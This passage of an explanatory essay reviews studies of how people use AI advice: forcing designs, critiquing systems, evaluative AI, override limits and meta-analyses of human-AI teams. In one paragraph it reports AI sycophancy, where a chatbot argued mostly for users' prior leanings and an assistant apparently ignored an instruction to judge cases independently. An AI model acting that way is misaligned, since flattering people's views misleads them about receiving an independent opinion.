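When the AI gave bad advice, the forcing designs undid part of the harm, but people still did much worse than they would have with no AI. Forcing also didn't significantly raise the overall score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have added almost five points overall, but the score rose by only one. This implies that the forcing designs made people do worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67 per cent of the time instead of 72. They seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

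Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so users' preferences may be a poor guide for companies choosing a design.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US doctors used a version of GPT-4 either from the start or after giving their own answers. The doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group answered first with ordinary reference works, then gave their answers to the AI, which compared them with its own. These doctors scored 75 per cent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. The group that had the AI from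 the start scored 85 per cent. The overall difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, but the doctors who had the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Doctors who answered before seeing the AI did no better than those who saw it first, but consulting it afterward clearly helped them. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

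A person who answers first may also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but judging by the transcripts, it didn't always do so. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, a chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Users may mistake such a reply for an independent second opinion. A designer could probably prevent this influence by having a separate copy of the model judge the case without seeing the person's answer.

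Other forcing designs have had little success. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied forcing designs to the plans that some AI tools show with their work. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some about neither.

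Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance. But people who answered them accepted flawed work significantly less often than people given the what-if questions, and not significantly less often than people given no questions. A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order on accuracy. It also reverses which tasks were harder, so one of the two analyses may have right and wrong answers swapped. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, although the group given them did worst in the unadjusted results.

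### Criticism in place of a proposal

A critiquing system points out possible flaws in a person's solution to a problem. It can work out its own solution and compare the two, or check the person's solution against rules. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, argues that such systems suit problems that nobody can fully specify in advance, because they can work with limited knowledge. For example, a program that has no information about the foreman at the loading dock can't find the best delivery route, but it can still warn the dispatcher that a van will arrive after a shop has closed.

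An early test took place in blood banking. Before a transfusion, a laboratory has to identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donor's cells. A technologist tests the blood against several samples of cells and rules out antibodies that don't fit the pattern of reactions. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which one group of technologists used a program that criticised their reasoning and another group worked without computer support.

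The technologists with the program made fewer misdiagnoses across four cases. If the program had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than once in 200,000 experiments. But the study compared the program with no help at all, so the result doesn't show that criticism works better than a recommendation.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs for helping people invest with a language model. The 21 participants chose from 31 funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old, using both designs in random order. In the feedback design, participants wrote what they planned to buy and sell and why, and the AI inserted comments into their text. In the other design, the AI recommended funds straight away.

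| | Feedback on their plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds they looked at | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Felt confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Said the AI gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Preferred this design | 10 people | 11 people |

Participants considered about 50% more funds when they had to make a plan first, but they took twice as long, mostly because of the writing. Their portfolios were slightly better balanced across countries and slightly worse across industries. The study was too small for these differences to be more than suggestive, and Reicherts and colleagues did no significance tests.

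Some participants welcomed the control the feedback design gave them. One said he had followed the AI's recommendations without thinking too much. Others found pressing a button more convenient, or wished the feedback were "less stuck in my way of doing things". Criticism can improve the plan a person already has, but a recommendation is more likely to produce a completely different one. One participant noticed that he had been looking for comments that confirmed his strategy.

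An AI can also criticise the majority in a group. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study in which a language model played devil's advocate but had limited effect on how well groups used AI advice. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said such an AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without the AI if the outcome was the same.

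### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a design he called evaluative AI. The program may remove unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The person chooses which option to examine, and the program shows the evidence for and against it.

One way to show how strongly each piece of evidence counts is its weight of evidence:

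weight = log₂ [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true, and P(e | not h) is the probability if h is false. Suppose a car won't start and a mechanic suspects a flat battery. If dim headlights are eight times as likely with a flat battery as with another fault, they count +3. If a receipt for a new battery in the glove box is a quarter as likely with a flat battery as with another fault, it counts −2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up to +1, which doubles the odds of a flat battery.

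The mechanic can then add something the program doesn't know, such as that the owner left the radio on all night. But if the program shows all the weights, their sum amounts to a recommendation, and a busy mechanic may look only at the sum.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments with a design based on these weights. People made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often than with an ordinary recommendation and explanation, though they rejected good advice slightly more often. They also focused more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge, which may have been sensible in these tasks but could be harmful if the program's evidence leaves out something important.

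*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) also tested showing people evidence for and against each option, but found no significant improvement. Participants paid little attention to the evidence and seemed to think much as people do with conventional AI advice.

### Making careful choices easier

The designs described so far mostly require more effort from users. In *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat instead studied how to make the strategies that decision theory recommends take less effort.

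Suppose a couple is comparing 20 flats on six criteria. To weigh everything, they would have to score each flat on each criterion, multiply each of the 120 scores by how much that criterion matters, and add up the results for each flat. Most people would instead drop every flat above a certain rent, then every flat without a balcony, and so on until one was left. This is quick, but it can eliminate an excellent flat that is £10 over their limit. If a program does the arithmetic, weighing everything takes much less work, and the couple still decides how much a balcony matters.

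Effort also affects whether people check an AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem. In another study it cites, a partial solution helped people reject wrong answers, but a complete one helped them more. Withholding information to make people think can therefore backfire if it also makes the answer harder to check.

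This suggests a simple improvement for the woman buying running shoes through an agent. The approval screen could show the size, price and delivery date she asked for beside those the agent found, so she would need only a few seconds to notice a wrong size. It could also list the two or three best pairs the agent rejected.

A program can also help with the smaller judgments that lead to a decision. In *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance* (Parkes, 2010), 122 people with little or no experience of insolvency decided whether to close a failing company or keep it trading. They answered a program's questions about the company, and the program turned their answers into a recommendation. One version used a person's earlier answers to suggest answers to intermediate questions, such as whether the insolvency practitioner would get paid. This version led people to recommendations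 closer to those of experts than did versions that only defined terms or gave no guidance.

But Parkes used a single case, and all three experts she consulted recommended closing the company. A program that always recommended closure would have done perfectly, so the test can't show whether the guidance helps people recognise a company worth saving.

### Limits on overrides

A designer can also let people change a machine's proposal but restrict how they do it. Goodwin and colleagues prohibited small adjustments in their forecasting experiment, but this backfired. They also advised people when to adjust, but people often ignored the advice, and accuracy didn't improve.

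In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tried nearly the reverse, letting people make only small changes to a statistical model's forecasts. More people chose to use the model than when they couldn't change its forecasts at all, and their forecasts became more accurate as a result. A tight limit attracted about as many people as a loose one, so a little control was enough to make the model acceptable. But like a hard limit in a cockpit, this kind of limit prevents people from making a large correction when one is needed, such as when a company's biggest customer has just gone bankrupt.

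### When the machine decides better

All these designs leave decisions with people, though the machine would sometimes decide better. When a person rejects a correct answer from the machine in favour of a wrong one, somebody may get the wrong treatment or lose money, and the person harmed is often not the one who made the choice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

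In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

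AI made people better at their tasks, but people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the results in the update include AI working alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Using the better of the two as the baseline also sets it slightly too high, because luck helps determine which one scores better in any one experiment. Still, two separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction.

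The average in the 2024 analysis combines gains and losses. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
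| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, the benefit of keeping people involved will disappear from one task after another as AI improves, even if people get no worse.

Medicine may have reached that point for difficult diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response to that result, and their doctors came much closer to the AI's score but still didn't beat it. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

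In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its AI was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases and physicians on 36 per cent. The physicians had reference materials but no AI. With a gap that large, overrides need to be very well chosen. If a person overrides a share q of the machine's answers, the overall accuracy changes by

q × (h − m)

where h is how often the person is right in those cases and m is how often the machine was. If physicians overrode one answer in ten at random, and h and m were 0.36 and 0.83 as in the study, they would get about five more diagnoses wrong per 100 patients. They would improve on the AI only if they could find the cases in which they were more likely to be right than it was.

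### Reasons to keep people choosing anyway

One reply is that somebody must be responsible for the decision. Patients and passengers want a person who can explain what happened and answer for it, and the law often requires one. This is mainly a claim about values, so we can't refute it with accuracy scores. But responsibility doesn't require a person to decide every case. A hospital can take responsibility for choosing the software and setting its thresholds. Blaming a doctor for approving advice she had no way to judge would be unfair to her and would do little to comfort the patient.

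People who have to answer for a decision may make it more carefully, and this part of the argument from responsibility can be tested. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people who expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias. This supports giving responsibility to someone who has the time and information to exercise it.

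There is good evidence that people also sometimes have goals the machine doesn't know about. The pilots in the fourth flight-planning case weighed fuel against risk differently, and one of Reicherts and colleagues' participants complained that the AI "doesn't know my current state of mind". The meta-analyses can't measure what such goals are worth, because they count only the results the original researchers chose to score.

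A disagreement doesn't always mean that the AI's advice is missing something, though. Many of those participants wanted to react to the latest economic news and dismissed the AI's advice for not doing so. The advice was based on long-term prospects and diversification, which suited their imaginary client, who wanted to invest cautiously for about ten years. Some participants had lost sight of that goal.

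When people's goals are unknown, there is more reason to let them set the goals and check the result than to let them do every step in between. The evidence for dividing work this way is promising but thin. In the 2026 update, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. But the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance.

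The evidence for the argument from unusual cases is mixed. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient on 49 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong, so they could have corrected many of its mistakes. But most of them lost that ability once they saw its answer. People also don't necessarily handle unusual cases better than AI does. In Microsoft's study, the AI outscored physicians by 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and by 33 on more typical emergency cases, where it was right 80 per cent of the time and physicians were right 47 per cent of the time.

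People are most useful when they have information the machine lacks, such as that a sensor is broken or that the patient has misunderstood a question. In these cases, it may be enough to let them report the problem and, if necessary, shut the system off, without asking them to approve every ordinary decision.

Many people want to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better. In a 2017 experiment, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot found that people gave up some of their expected winnings to keep control of their choices. The result is evidence that people value choosing, but whether others should respect that preference is a question of values. The case for respecting it is strong when the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, as with a flat, a career or a marriage, but much weaker when they fall on someone else. A radiologist may prefer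 to judge every mammogram unaided, but the patient has no reason to accept a higher risk of a missed cancer to satisfy that preference.
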